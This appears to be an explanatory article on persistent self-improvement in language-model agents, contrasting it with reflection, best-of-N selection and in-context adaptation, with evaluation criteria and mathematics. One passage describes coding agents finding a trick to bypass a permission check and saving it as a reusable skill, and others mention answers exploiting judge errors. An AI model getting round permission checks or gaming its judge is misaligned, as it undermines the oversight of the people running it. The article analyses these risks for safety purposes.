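# Persistent self-improvement in language-model agents, and how it differs from reflection, best-of-N selection and in-context adaptation

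## What an agent keeps and what it loses when a task ends

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that lets it open files, run programs, read the results and choose what to do next. Persistent self-improvement happens when an agent's own work leaves behind a change that makes the same agent better at later tasks, including tasks that had no part in producing it.

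Researchers use "self-improvement" to mean more than lasting changes to an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found the term applied to models that revise a draft, models that train on their own output and agents that rewrite their own code. Only some of these change the agent itself rather than just its current output. Reflection, best-of-N selection and in-context adaptation are common ways to get a better result from an agent, but all of them can leave it no more capable on later tasks. Whether an improvement lasts depends on where the agent stores it.

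### The parts of an agent

The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In ordinary use, a model computes with its weights to produce each fragment of text but does not change them, so after answering a million questions it still has the weights it was released with. Some research systems do adjust weights during use, which is called test-time training. Chen and colleagues place these adjustments between temporary and permanent because they last for a session.

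The context window is the text the model can read during one run. It holds the user's request, the files the agent has opened, the results of its commands and what the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (word fragments) available to the model when it generates text. An agent that seems to learn as it works is usually adding text to its context, which the software discards when the run ends. The software also discards the model's temporary internal calculations, which engineers cache to save time. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, do not count these calculations as learning, because they arise whenever a model produces output.

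The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is everything around the model: the standing instructions, the tools, the memory files, and the code that decides when to call the model and when to stop. It outlasts a run because it consists of ordinary files, and the next run starts from the same files unless somebody has edited them. The agent can make such edits itself, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats them as structural updates rather than temporary changes to working memory.

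Saved memory is the part of the scaffold that an agent writes to most often. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, begins each session with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's documentation. Knowledge carries over in files of instructions that the user writes and files of notes that the agent writes for itself from the user's corrections. Both load at the start of every conversation. The model reads this saved memory like any other text in its context window, so the memory can influence what the model does but cannot guarantee it.

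An episode is one attempt at one task, from an empty context to the end of the run. Retained state is whatever survives the episode: weights, saved notes, tools and code. A fresh instance is the agent started again with an empty context and only its retained state. An "empty" context can still contain text. In Claude Code, the instruction files, the agent's notes, the names of some tools and short descriptions of its skills all load before the user types anything. The context includes work from earlier episodes only if it was saved to a file.

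### How the three techniques work

In reflection, the model criticises its own attempt in words and tries again with the criticism in its context. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built the plainest version:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. The same model, under a different prompt, writes feedback on that answer. The prompt asks for feedback that points at something specific and proposes an action.
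3. The model receives the task, its earlier answers and the feedback together, and writes a new answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a stopping rule applies, after four rounds at most in their experiments.

One of their examples is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which the rewritten function uses. No training takes place at any step. The feedback carries over to the next round because it stays in the prompt, which gets longer each time.

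*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the same month, adds a judge to the loop. A judge is whatever scores answers or changes. It can be a unit test (a small program that checks another program's output), an answer key, a person or a model. Papers also call it an evaluator, a verifier or a reward model, depending on what kind of judge it is. In Reflexion, an actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a third component uses the score and the history of the attempt to write a short lesson, and the actor starts over with that lesson in its context. Reflexion usually stores one to three lessons at a time.

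Shinn and colleagues call the store "long-term memory" and each new try an episode, so in their sense a lesson does last beyond an episode. These terms can mislead, because the lesson is kept for the next try at the same task. Whether the agent ever uses it on a different task depends on what the scaffold does with it afterwards.

In best-of-N selection, the scaffold gives the model the same prompt N times, and the answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A judge scores the answers without criticizing them, and the scaffold returns the highest-scoring answer and discards the rest. The method goes back to early work on training models from human feedback. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. They sampled between 8 and 512 summaries of a Reddit post, scored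 them with a model that predicts which summary people would prefer, and kept the highest-scoring one, a procedure they describe as "requiring no training". *WebGPT* (2021) uses the same method under the name rejection sampling. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the judge is a separate model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct and ranks 100 solutions to each problem.

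In best-of-N selection, all N answers come from the same unchanged model. Raising N or improving the judge changes which answer the user sees. A larger N can improve the selected answer, but according to a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it also makes it easier to select an answer that exploits an error in the judge.

In-context adaptation occurs when text in the context window changes a model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. It involves little iteration. A user, a tool or the agent itself adds relevant text to the window, such as worked examples, a manual or an error message. The model reads it along with the task, and the output reflects both. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the effect widely known with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, though they credited earlier work on GPT-2 with a first attempt. They typically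 placed 10 to 100 solved examples before a new question, as many as would fit in a 2,048-token window. They contrasted this with fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on examples.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model given examples in its prompt learns something new or recognises a pattern from its training. Either way, the examples affect the model only while they remain in the context window. Reflection relies on the same mechanism, but the model writes the helpful text itself.

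Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their survey of agents that plan and use tools. They separate methods that add computation while keeping the weights frozen from methods that further train the weights to incorporate successful strategies.

### Monday and Tuesday

Suppose an online shop's program for calculating delivery dates fails for orders placed at the end of a month. It adds one to the day and gives a delivery date of 32 January. The project already has a test that exposes the bug. On Monday, an agent gets the task of fixing it.

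If the agent works by reflection, its first patch turns the 32nd into the 1st of the following month. The test still fails, because an order placed on 30 April is given the arrival date 31 April. The model writes that it had assumed 31 days in every month and should look for a calendar function. It finds one in the project, `add_days`, and the second patch passes.

If the agent uses best-of-N with N set to eight, the scaffold samples eight patches from one prompt and runs the test on each. Six fail and two pass, and the scaffold keeps one of the two without recording why the six failed.

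Or the agent may first read the project's documentation, where the programmers explain that code should use `add_days` for calendar dates. Its first patch does so and passes.

On Tuesday the shop has another broken program, one that sends payment reminders and goes wrong at the end of February. A fresh instance takes the job. What it has depends on Monday as follows:

- **After reflection:** the original weights, the original scaffold and the new request. The remark about month lengths disappeared with Monday's context.
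- **After best-of-N:** the same weights, scaffold and request. The seven unused patches and all the test results are gone too, unless the scaffold happened to log them.
- **After reading the documentation:** the same again. The documentation is still in the project, so the agent can read it a second time, and will have to.

Tuesday's agent is as likely as Monday's to assume that every month has 31 days. The delivery program now works, but the change is in the shop's software, not in the agent. A new instance that opens the repaired file may copy the approach, but so could a rival company's agent or a newly hired programmer. A trial that showed the repaired file to one agent and hid it from another would therefore measure the effect of seeing the file rather than any lasting change in the agent.

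The agent could save something before Monday's run ends. It could write a note in a memory file that the scaffold loads at startup: "Months differ in length; use `add_days`." It could also add a test that feeds the delivery program the last day of every month, or store the task and the successful patch as training data for the developer to use later.

| Saved on Monday | What the fresh instance has on Tuesday | What must still happen before it helps |
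|---|---|---|
| A note | The old weights, with the note in its context from the first step | The note must fit the new task, and the model must act on it |
| A test | The old weights, no memory of Monday, and one more check in the project | Somebody must run it; it guards the delivery program and does not cover the reminders |
| Training data | The old weights, no memory of Monday, and a file that it has no reason to open | The developer must train the model on the data and put the new weights into service |

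What the agent can save also depends on the technique it used on Monday. Reflection produces a written reason, which is easy to save as a note. Best-of-N produces a graded set, two patches that passed and six that failed, which is awkward as a note but useful for training. Reading the documentation gives the agent a pointer to a page that people already maintain, and saving the pointer may be wiser than saving a copy that will go out of date.

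### Answer, record, system

The example involves an answer, a record and a system. The answer is the repaired delivery program. The record is the stored patches, test results and written criticism, which someone could learn from. The system is the agent itself, made up of the weights and scaffold that a new instance starts with, including any notes the scaffold loads. An agent can produce a good answer without leaving a record, and it can leave a detailed record that never changes the system.

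Work on human feedback has an established method for using selected answers to change a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that shares its title with the review above, describes this method, called rejection sampling. The developer generates several completions for each of many prompts, ranks them with a reward model, keeps the best, and fine-tunes the starting model on them. Without the fine-tuning, this is best-of-N selection over many prompts, which produces good answers but leaves the model unchanged.

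An agent's answers can change a different system from the one that wrote them. Stiennon and colleagues included some of their best-of-N summaries in the batches they sent to human labellers, then trained later reward models on the labellers' choices, so the summaries influenced the models used to judge summaries. Niu and colleagues do not count a gain as improvement of the deployed system when a pipeline stores signals from use and the benefit arrives only through a later round of training.

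A text file can be either a record or part of the system. The note about month lengths is only a record if no later run opens the folder it is in. Once the scaffold loads it at startup, the note is a persistent change, meaning a change in retained state that affects later episodes.

A saved note may make later instances perform worse. Suppose the note recommends `add_days`, which counts every day, but the shop's warehouse schedule counts only working days. A fresh instance that follows the note will get the schedule wrong, where an instance without it might have read the surrounding code and got it right. Chen and colleagues see a general hazard in this, because a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads instead of disappearing when the episode ends, as a mistake in a single answer does.

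Showing that a lasting change is also an improvement requires testing it on held-out tasks, which are tasks that played no part in producing or selecting the change. The delivery program doesn't qualify, because the note came out of it. The reminder program qualifies unless the developer used it to select the note, for example by trying five wordings on it and keeping the one that worked best. The agent must also attempt the tasks as a fresh instance. If Monday's conversation is still in the context window, a success on the reminder program may come from the conversation instead of the note. An informative test compares two fresh instances, one with the note and one without it, on programs that neither the note's writer nor anyone who edited it had used.

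## Definitions of lasting improvement and the tests they imply

Comparing an agent that has a saved note with one that lacks it only makes sense if we can clearly distinguish the agent from its current run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 survey by Zhe Ren and colleagues, makes this distinction in mathematical notation, and other authors make roughly the same one. They agree less about which changes should be called "self-improvement".

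### The agent as weights plus scaffold

Ren and colleagues describe an agent at time *t* by its configuration:

*A*ₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, whose memory component includes the rules for reading and writing memory. A working agent also has an execution state, *X*, which consists of the context and other temporary material. The survey leaves *X* out of the configuration because the software typically discards it after a task.

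In slightly simplified notation, the agent takes action *a* with probability π(*a* | *X*; θ, Σ). Changing θ or Σ makes it a different agent, whereas changing *X* only changes the situation it is in.

A retry only touches *X*. Let *X*₀ be a context that contains nothing but the task, *a*₁ the first answer and *f* the criticism of it:

- **First attempt:** the agent draws *a*₁ from π(*a* | *X*₀; θ, Σ).
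- **Retry:** it draws *a*₂ from π(*a* | *X*₁; θ, Σ), where *X*₁ is *X*₀ with *a*₁ and *f* added.
- **A new task the next day:** it draws from π(*a* | *X*₀′; θ, Σ), where *X*₀′ contains only the new task.

The retry may go much better than the first attempt because *X*₁ contains the criticism. But neither *a*₁ nor *f* appears in the last line, and θ and Σ are unchanged, so the retry does not affect the probability of any answer to the new task. Best-of-N draws N times from the first line and keeps one result, while in-context adaptation starts from a fuller *X*₀, and neither changes θ or Σ.

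Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as an operation on the configuration itself:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₜ, *E*(π; Σₜ, *C*ₜ))

*E* is a procedure that the agent carries out on some set of tasks *C* to produce a signal, such as a test result, a written criticism or a proposed edit. *U* takes that signal and the history of earlier configurations, and commits a change to the weights or the scaffold. The survey calls this operator "self-induced" because the signal comes from the agent's own activity. The agent can perform the update itself by editing Σ directly, or it can supply experience that an outside training program uses to adjust θ. The Monday agent's note about month lengths is a direct edit of Σ, while training on its stored patches would update θ.

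*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) breaks *U* into three steps: generating a candidate configuration, getting feedback on it, and deciding what to retain. This breakdown helps explain why reflection looks so much like self-improvement. Reflection also generates candidates and gets feedback on them, but its candidates are answers, and it has no step that writes anything back into the agent.

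These equations do not require the new configuration to be better than the old one. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a study of the evidence behind claims of self-improvement, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) say explicitly that retaining state does not establish that it improves later performance.

### Ladders of change

Several groups sort changes into levels, from a corrected answer up to a new way of producing corrections. Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish four kinds of change, partly following earlier surveys. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses three. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about robots, uses a rubric from L0 to L3.

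| What the change affects | Chen, Zhu and Zheng | Gong and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current task only | Task-local correction | Local improvement | L0: task-local adaptation |
| Later tasks | Persistent change | Persistent system adaptation | L1: persistent capability gain |
| The improver, which proposes changes to the agent | Structural change | Recursive development | L2: inherited process revision; L3 if the revised improver demonstrably works better |
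| The judge, or the definition of success | Criterion change | Recursive development | L2 or L3, since the rubric counts feedback as part of the improver |

The rows match less closely than they appear to in the table. Chen, Zhu and Zheng classify a change by what it alters, so a note that makes every later run worse is still a persistent change. Han and colleagues grade the evidence for a claim, and L1 requires that later attempts benefit. The harmful note has no obvious place on their rubric, because the system has kept it, which rules out L0, but it doesn't help later attempts, as L1 requires.

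Gong and colleagues also warn against reading their levels as a single scale. The levels reflect how long a change lasts, how much of itself the system may modify, and how much of the loop runs without outside intervention, and any of these can increase without the others. For example, one agent can revise an answer without human involvement but retain nothing from the revision, while another makes permanent changes that a person approves one at a time.

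A robot gives the clearest example of the upper rows. If it trains on its failed grasps, it may grip better tomorrow. If it also notices that its data contain few examples of objects slipping, and collects data differently from then on, it has changed its improver. Testing whether the new procedure leads to more improvement than the old one requires a separate experiment that compares the two improvers from the same starting point. An agent can also improve lastingly without changing its improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that a loop with a fixed improver can still produce real, repeatable gains, and that many useful systems work this way.

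Han and colleagues classify a change as L0, their lowest level, if the system discards it at a *declared* reset, so anyone who claims persistence has to say what the reset clears. The choice of reset can change the classification. Reflexion, described earlier, keeps its written lessons between tries at the same task. Those lessons persist through a reset between tries that spares the lesson store, but not through a reset between tasks that clears it. Han and colleagues look at what survives when the context, the environment and the task's starting conditions all return to their initial state. By that standard, weights that a system changes for one task and then restores are also L0, even though weights are usually the most durable part of an agent.

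### What "self-improvement" covers

Chen and colleagues, in the survey of 1,250 papers, define self-improvement broadly. They count a system as improving itself when it helps produce a better version "of itself or of its own outputs", as judged by some evaluator. The second patch that the Monday agent wrote after criticising its first would qualify. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is similarly inclusive. Its spectrum of self-improvement runs from choosing which stored skill to use, which it lists as lasting only for the session, through writing new skills ("persistent"), to fine-tuning ("permanent").

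Other authors reserve the term for changes that outlast the task. *Agents in the Large* (2026) describes agent self-improvement as turning accumulated context into persistent changes to the agent. Zhou and colleagues similarly define recursive self-improvement as a system modifying itself, retaining the modification, and using the revised version both for later tasks and for making further changes. Ren and colleagues also belong in this group, although their usage is inconsistent. The historical part of their survey describes agents that revise plans on the fly through in-context learning as "short-horizon self-improvement", but their formal definition a few pages later excludes anything that only alters *X*.

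*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a technical overview by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (March 2026), is harder to place. It lists inference refinement, which improves answers without changing the model's parameters, as one stage of a self-improving system. This looks like the broad usage, but the overview also says that self-improvement is "not a one-off refinement" and requires outputs from one round to feed the next. Best-of-N alone does not meet that requirement, but it becomes part of the loop if its answers are used in the next round of training. Yang and colleagues are therefore closer to the stricter authors than their list of stages suggests. Chen and colleagues do disagree with the stricter authors, but more about the label than the facts, since they also order methods by persistence and write that refined outputs "evaporate when the episode ends".

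The broad usage is useful for studying methods that share components. Chen and colleagues note that the same scoring signal can rank candidate answers while a model is in use or train the model afterwards, and that several systems do both. A judge that scores certain kinds of answers wrongly causes problems in either role, so it makes sense to survey both uses together. Someone who needs only one program repaired also has little reason to care whether the agent retains anything afterwards.

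The narrow usage matters for predicting what an agent will do next. Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that find the same trick for bypassing a permission check. One produces an unsafe response and retains nothing. The other saves the trick as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the trick again in later work, and a model trained on that work may learn it too. Calling both events "self-improvement" because both raised a score would miss the difference that matters for safety, which is whether the agent kept the trick. The term "persistent self-improvement" avoids most of this confusion if its users can show persistence and improvement separately.

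### Six tests

None of these works lists all six of the tests below. The protocol in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is perhaps the closest, with separate criteria for task gains, retained capabilities and improved update procedures. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng's summary, it calls for sealed test tasks, a baseline that receives no update, repeated runs and controls with matched resources.

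**Something is retained.** Every strict definition requires this, and it is the easiest requirement to test, by comparing the weights and the scaffold's files before and after the episode. If nothing differs, any gain came from the answer or the context. Chen, Zhu and Zheng want every paper to state what persists between rounds.

**A fresh instance uses it.** Han and colleagues look for the benefit in later independent attempts, after the reset, and Zhou and colleagues require the revised system to carry out subsequent tasks. A system can write a change without benefiting from it. *Disentangling Agent Self-Evolution*, according to a summary by DAIR.AI, measures the two abilities separately by having one model edit the memory, tools, prompts and skills while another tries to use the edits. A log that shows the fresh instance opening a note is therefore only partial evidence that it benefited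 from the note.

**Performance on held-out tasks improves.** Chen, Zhu and Zheng make this their central requirement for any claim of a better agent, and they credit the principle to earlier surveys, including Wu and colleagues'. They hold that a test task no longer counts as held out if it was used to choose the change, a saved version of the model or a setting. They also require an independent grader. If the judge that selected the changes scores long answers too highly, the agent will learn to write long answers, and the same judge will reward length on the held-out tasks too, so new tasks alone don't remove the bias.

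**The gain disappears when the change is removed.** An agent that does better after saving a note may simply have faced easier tasks. *Organon* (2026), which examines an agent that revises its own components during scientific searches, notes a similar limit in its own records. It analyses one run on each of 21 tasks, and revisions accumulate and interact within a run, so progress after a revision does not show that the revision caused it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes testing whether an improver benefits from its past repairs by withholding the knowledge it acquired and keeping everything else the same. It counts a result as "controlled" only if the experiment does this with matched learners and budgets. The same test works for a note, a skill or a set of weights.

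Removing a change can also show that the agent was better off without it. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared agents with and without earlier experience on AI research tasks. When the experience came from the same task, every model improved on more tasks than it did worse on. Kimi improved on 17 of 32 tasks and did worse on 10, although its average change was slightly negative. When the experience came from other tasks, five models still improved on more of the 19 target tasks than they did worse on, but Gemini and LongCat did worse on more. Experience that helps an agent when it repeats a task may therefore hurt its performance on other tasks.

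A removal test can miss the effect of a change that has had time to spread. If the developer has trained the model on work that followed a note, deleting the note may make no difference, because the lesson is now in the weights. Gong and colleagues raise the same problem for unsafe behaviour, where downstream effects may remain after the original source is removed. If performance doesn't drop after a removal, evaluators have to rule this out before concluding that the change was useless.

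**It beats an equal-budget comparison.** Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask what the same computation would have achieved without the update, for instance through best-of-N sampling or a larger search with the original system. For example, an unchanged agent might fix 40% of date bugs per attempt, while the same agent with a long file of notes fixes 60% but uses twice as much computation per attempt. Given a reliable test to pick out a success, two independent attempts by the unchanged agent would fix 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%, so the notes make the agent better per attempt but slightly worse per unit of computation. Without a reliable test, the second attempt is worth less, and the agent with notes may do better.

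Not everyone treats this comparison as part of the definition. Han and colleagues require matched resources for L3 but do not list them among the minimum evidence for L1. Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for a comparison with other uses of the same resources when researchers credit a gain to the improvement loop. They distinguish between the budget for answering test questions, the budget for finding the change, and the total resources used, including failed candidates and human work. Researchers who claim equal budgets need to say which of these they matched, because a change can do better than the alternatives at the same test budget but worse at the same total resources.

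*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows why the size of the budget also matters. Its experiment uses no language model. A search procedure repairs small logic programs by changing their operators (AND, OR, XOR), and its permissions determine which operators it may change. One version tries candidates blindly. The other records the inputs on which earlier candidates failed and skips any candidate that would fail on them again. For programs with eight inputs and full permissions, 2,187 targets are reachable. The blind version needs 1,094 calls to the checker on average, and the version with memory needs about 10, not counting the work of deciding what to skip. Both versions can reach all 2,187 targets if they run long enough. When the permissions cover only the operators next to the inputs, only 81 targets are reachable, however long the search runs.

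A saved change can therefore help in two ways. It may make solutions easier to find, in which case the unchanged agent can catch up with enough attempts and a good enough judge. Or it may make new solutions possible, for example by giving the agent a permission or tool it lacked, in which case extra attempts won't let the unchanged agent catch up. A higher benchmark score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

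**The improvement survives later updates without loss elsewhere.** *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* asks whether a change stays useful as the model, task or hardware shifts, including when the system's own improvements cause the shift. *Work Agents* (2026) says an agent should adapt while preserving unfinished responsibilities and maintaining the quality of work people have already accepted. Han and colleagues likewise want robots to retain their earlier capabilities. This test takes the longest because it requires rechecking old tasks after each update. It also has to cover more than skill because, as Gong and colleagues point out, a fine-tuned model can become more capable but less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

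### Hard cases

The Monday agent saves its note in a folder that the scaffold never opens. The note passes the retention test but fails the next one, because a fresh instance behaves identically with and without it. It is doubtful whether the note is part of the agent under Ren and colleagues' definition, because their memory component includes the rules for retrieval and no rule leads to this file. If a programmer later adds the folder to the startup instructions and the agent gets better, the note and the edit produced the gain together, since removing either would undo it.

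A scaffold can cache answers by storing each question with its answer and returning that answer when the question is repeated. The cache outlasts the episode, fresh instances benefit from it, and deleting it removes the benefit. On repeated questions, it also beats any equal-budget comparison, since a lookup takes almost no compute. It fails on held-out tasks because it helps only with questions it has already stored.

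The criteria differ here. Han and colleagues define L1 in terms of "later independent attempts or tasks", and a second attempt at the same question seems to qualify. That wording suits robots, because no two grasps of a cup are quite the same. When a text question is repeated word for word, though, it counts pure lookup as improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng would presumably not accept the cache as a better agent in general, but they do allow claims of limited scope. If half of a help desk's questions are repeats, "this agent answers repeated questions faster" is true and worth knowing. A score based largely on repeats does not support the broader claim that the agent has become better at answering questions. Rewording the questions would be a simple way to find out how far the cache's benefit extends.

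**A change that a human installs.** *Agentic inverse design of spatially programmed materials* (2026) describes a protocol in which people hold the keys. After finishing a task, the agent looks for evidence that a change is worthwhile, either a recurring problem or one large, avoidable inefficiency with a clear cause. If it finds some, it writes a specific proposal, and a human must approve a limited trial. The agent then restores the original setup and reports the results. A human makes a second decision to adopt the change, reject it or ask for more data. (The protocol comes as an illustration, with no measured gain.)

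The six tests do not depend on who approved the update, and sources disagree on whether the result is *self*-improvement. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines self-evolution by the "locus of autonomy" and contrasts it with pipelines in which engineers curate the data and schedule the updates. Yang and colleagues require a loop that is fully automated once it is running, which would rule out two rounds of human approval. Chen and colleagues treat human review as a separate axis, so under their definition this case is self-improvement with a human in the loop. In the formula in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the agent's own work produces the signal, but the formula does not specify who authorises *U*.

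Keeping the human's role separate seems more useful, because approval reveals little about where the idea came from. In the materials protocol, the agent finds the problem and drafts the change. If a programmer rewrites the agent's prompt after reading a book on calendars, the agent may improve just as much and for just as long, but not through its own work.

Suppose an agent stores its lessons with an outside service, gets better at held-out tasks for three months, and loses access when the service closes. Its improvement can reasonably be called persistent even though it was later lost. Ren and colleagues allow for this, since they treat the changes that *U* commits as durable but say they "may be undone". The claim of improvement applies to the configuration the agent had while the service ran, which differs from the one it has now. Changes to weights can also be reversed. *The Hitchhiker's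 Guide to Agentic AI* labels fine-tuning "permanent", but a developer who kept the old weights can restore them in an afternoon.

The shutdown is also an unplanned removal test. If performance on comparable tasks falls back to its old level and nothing else has changed, the stored lessons were probably responsible for the gain. If performance holds steady, either the lessons never mattered or they were already stored somewhere else, for instance in the weights after training on the agent's past work. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a copy of the model saved before that training, run on the same tasks without the service.

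## The mathematics of selecting, conditioning and retaining

Best-of-N selection and in-context adaptation can each multiply an agent's success rate without changing its weights or scaffold. In simple cases, algebra gives the size of the gain and the share of it that a fresh instance would keep if the developer trained the model on the selected answers.

### Picking the best of N answers

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all N fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A perfect judge finds a right answer whenever the batch contains one. Best-of-N therefore succeeds with probability

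1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.2 and N = 8, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so selection succeeds about 83% of the time. Selection does not change *p*, so a single attempt at the next task of the same difficulty still succeeds 20% of the time.

Real judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the scaffold returns a random accepted answer, or a random answer if the judge accepts none. Each attempt has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of being right and accepted, and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of being wrong and accepted. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, and extra attempts cannot raise the success rate above that.

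| N | Success with a perfect judge | Success with the 90/10 judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 33% |
| 4 | 59% | 49% |
| 8 | 83% | 63% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 69% |

Asking the judge again helps if it errs at random on each call. A majority of three calls is then wrong only 2.8% of the time, and 90% of accepted answers are right. Lu proves more generally that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of checks, provided the checks are independent. If the judge always misjudges the same answers, more calls won't change its verdict.

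The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every task. An agent that always solves a fifth of its tasks and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 20% too, but best-of-8 does not raise it. Most real collections of tasks lie between these extremes, so using an average success rate in the formula overstates what selection will achieve.

### How far selection moves the answers

Judges often give graded scores instead of a pass or a fail. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the selected answer for that case, assuming no two answers get the same score. Let *F*(*y*) be the probability that one attempt scores no higher than answer *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Selection returns *y* when all N attempts score no higher than *y* but do not all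 score lower, which has probability

*F*(*y*)ᴺ − *F*⁻(*y*)ᴺ

If there are only two possible answers and the right one scores higher, then *F* = 1 and *F*⁻ = 1 − *p* for the right answer, and the expression reduces to the earlier formula.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far this distribution has moved from the model's own. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the selected answers. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms. Many papers had reported this upper bound as the exact value.

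The log N term arises because selection can return an answer only if at least one of the N attempts produced it. The probability of that is at most N times the answer's original probability, so selection can't make any answer more than N times as likely. For N = 8 the bound is 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20, so the answers selection returns become at most about 3.3 times as likely on geometric average. With a thousand attempts, the bound is only 5.9.

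The bound is close to the true divergence when every answer is improbable, as with long prose, which the model rarely repeats exactly. It can be far off when there are few possible answers. In an example from the paper, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the bound keeps growing with N.

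Developers usually want a small divergence, because it suggests that the selected answers preserve most of what the original model could do. The divergence measures only the shift in the selected answers, not any change in the model. Best-of-N can raise the probability of any answer by at most a factor of N, so if the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, best-of-8 solves it at most eight times in a million. Selection can't find a solution that the model never produces.

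### Context as a temporary weight change

In-context adaptation changes the distribution the model samples from. Some theorists describe this as a weight change that lasts as long as the context does, which readers can easily mistake for a claim that the model has been retrained.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer gathers information from the rest of the context, and the next layer, a small neural network, processes each position separately with fixed weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) shows that one simplified attention layer can reproduce the result of a step of training.

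Suppose the context contains two solved examples, in which the input 1 has the answer 2 and the input 2 has the answer 4, and then asks for the answer to 3. A linear model predicts *y* = *Wx*, and let *W* start at 0. Training by gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting weights in the direction that reduces the error) would change *W* in one step by

Δ*W* = (η/2) × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 5η

where η is the step size. With η = 0.4, *W* becomes 2 and the prediction for the input 3 is 6.

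An attention layer can make the same prediction of 6 without changing *W*. It multiplies each example's answer by the product of that example's input and the new input, which gives 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 and 4 × (2 × 3) = 24. It then adds these and scales the sum by η/2 = 0.2 to get 6. Deleting the two examples leaves the sum with no terms, so the prediction goes back to 0. The layer recomputes the sum from the examples for each prediction.

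von Oswald and colleagues first proved that suitable attention weights exist and then trained a single layer on freshly generated regression problems. Its predictions matched those of one gradient-descent step almost perfectly. The proof leaves out the softmax, a step in which standard attention turns its scores into proportions. It also concerns regression, and it assumes that each input arrives already joined to its answer, although the paper offers some evidence that earlier layers can learn to join them. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that these conditions limit how much the result can explain about practical transformers. The original authors themselves expected it to cover only part of a complex process.

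Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, removed most of these restrictions. Let *A*(*x*) be the output of the attention layer for a piece of text *x* on its own, *A*(*C*, *x*) its output when the context *C* comes first, and *W* the first weight matrix of the network that follows. In the simplest version of their theorem, the block of layers gives the same output with the context as it would give without it if *W* changed by

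Δ*W* = *W* [*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)] *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

Multiplying *W* + Δ*W* by *A*(*x*) gives *W A*(*C*, *x*), which is exactly what the network receives when the context is present. The theorem requires only that *A*(*x*) is not zero, and it holds for softmax attention and other layers that can take in a context. The change Δ*W* has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row of numbers, so it is a very restricted edit. A follow-up, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), extends the result to other positions in the text and other blocks of the model, still with a rank-one change.

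Suppose the matrices are single numbers, with *W* = 2, and the context raises the attention output for one word from 3 to 4.5. The formula gives Δ*W* = 1, so the edited weight times the output without context, 3 × 3, equals the original weight times the output with context, 2 × 4.5. For another word, the same context might raise the output from 1 to 2, which gives Δ*W* = 2. Because the equivalent weight change differs between words, in general no single edit to the weights reproduces the context's effect exactly. Without the context, *A*(*C*, *x*) is *A*(*x*), so the bracket in the formula and Δ*W* are both zero.

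Dherin and colleagues call this update implicit because the computer never performs it. The update describes a different calculation that would have had the same output. This equality holds for any prompt, even in a model with random weights, so it is not evidence that the context taught the model anything useful. Their evidence of useful learning comes from an experiment with transformers trained on linear regression, in which the implicit changes and ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error in similar ways.

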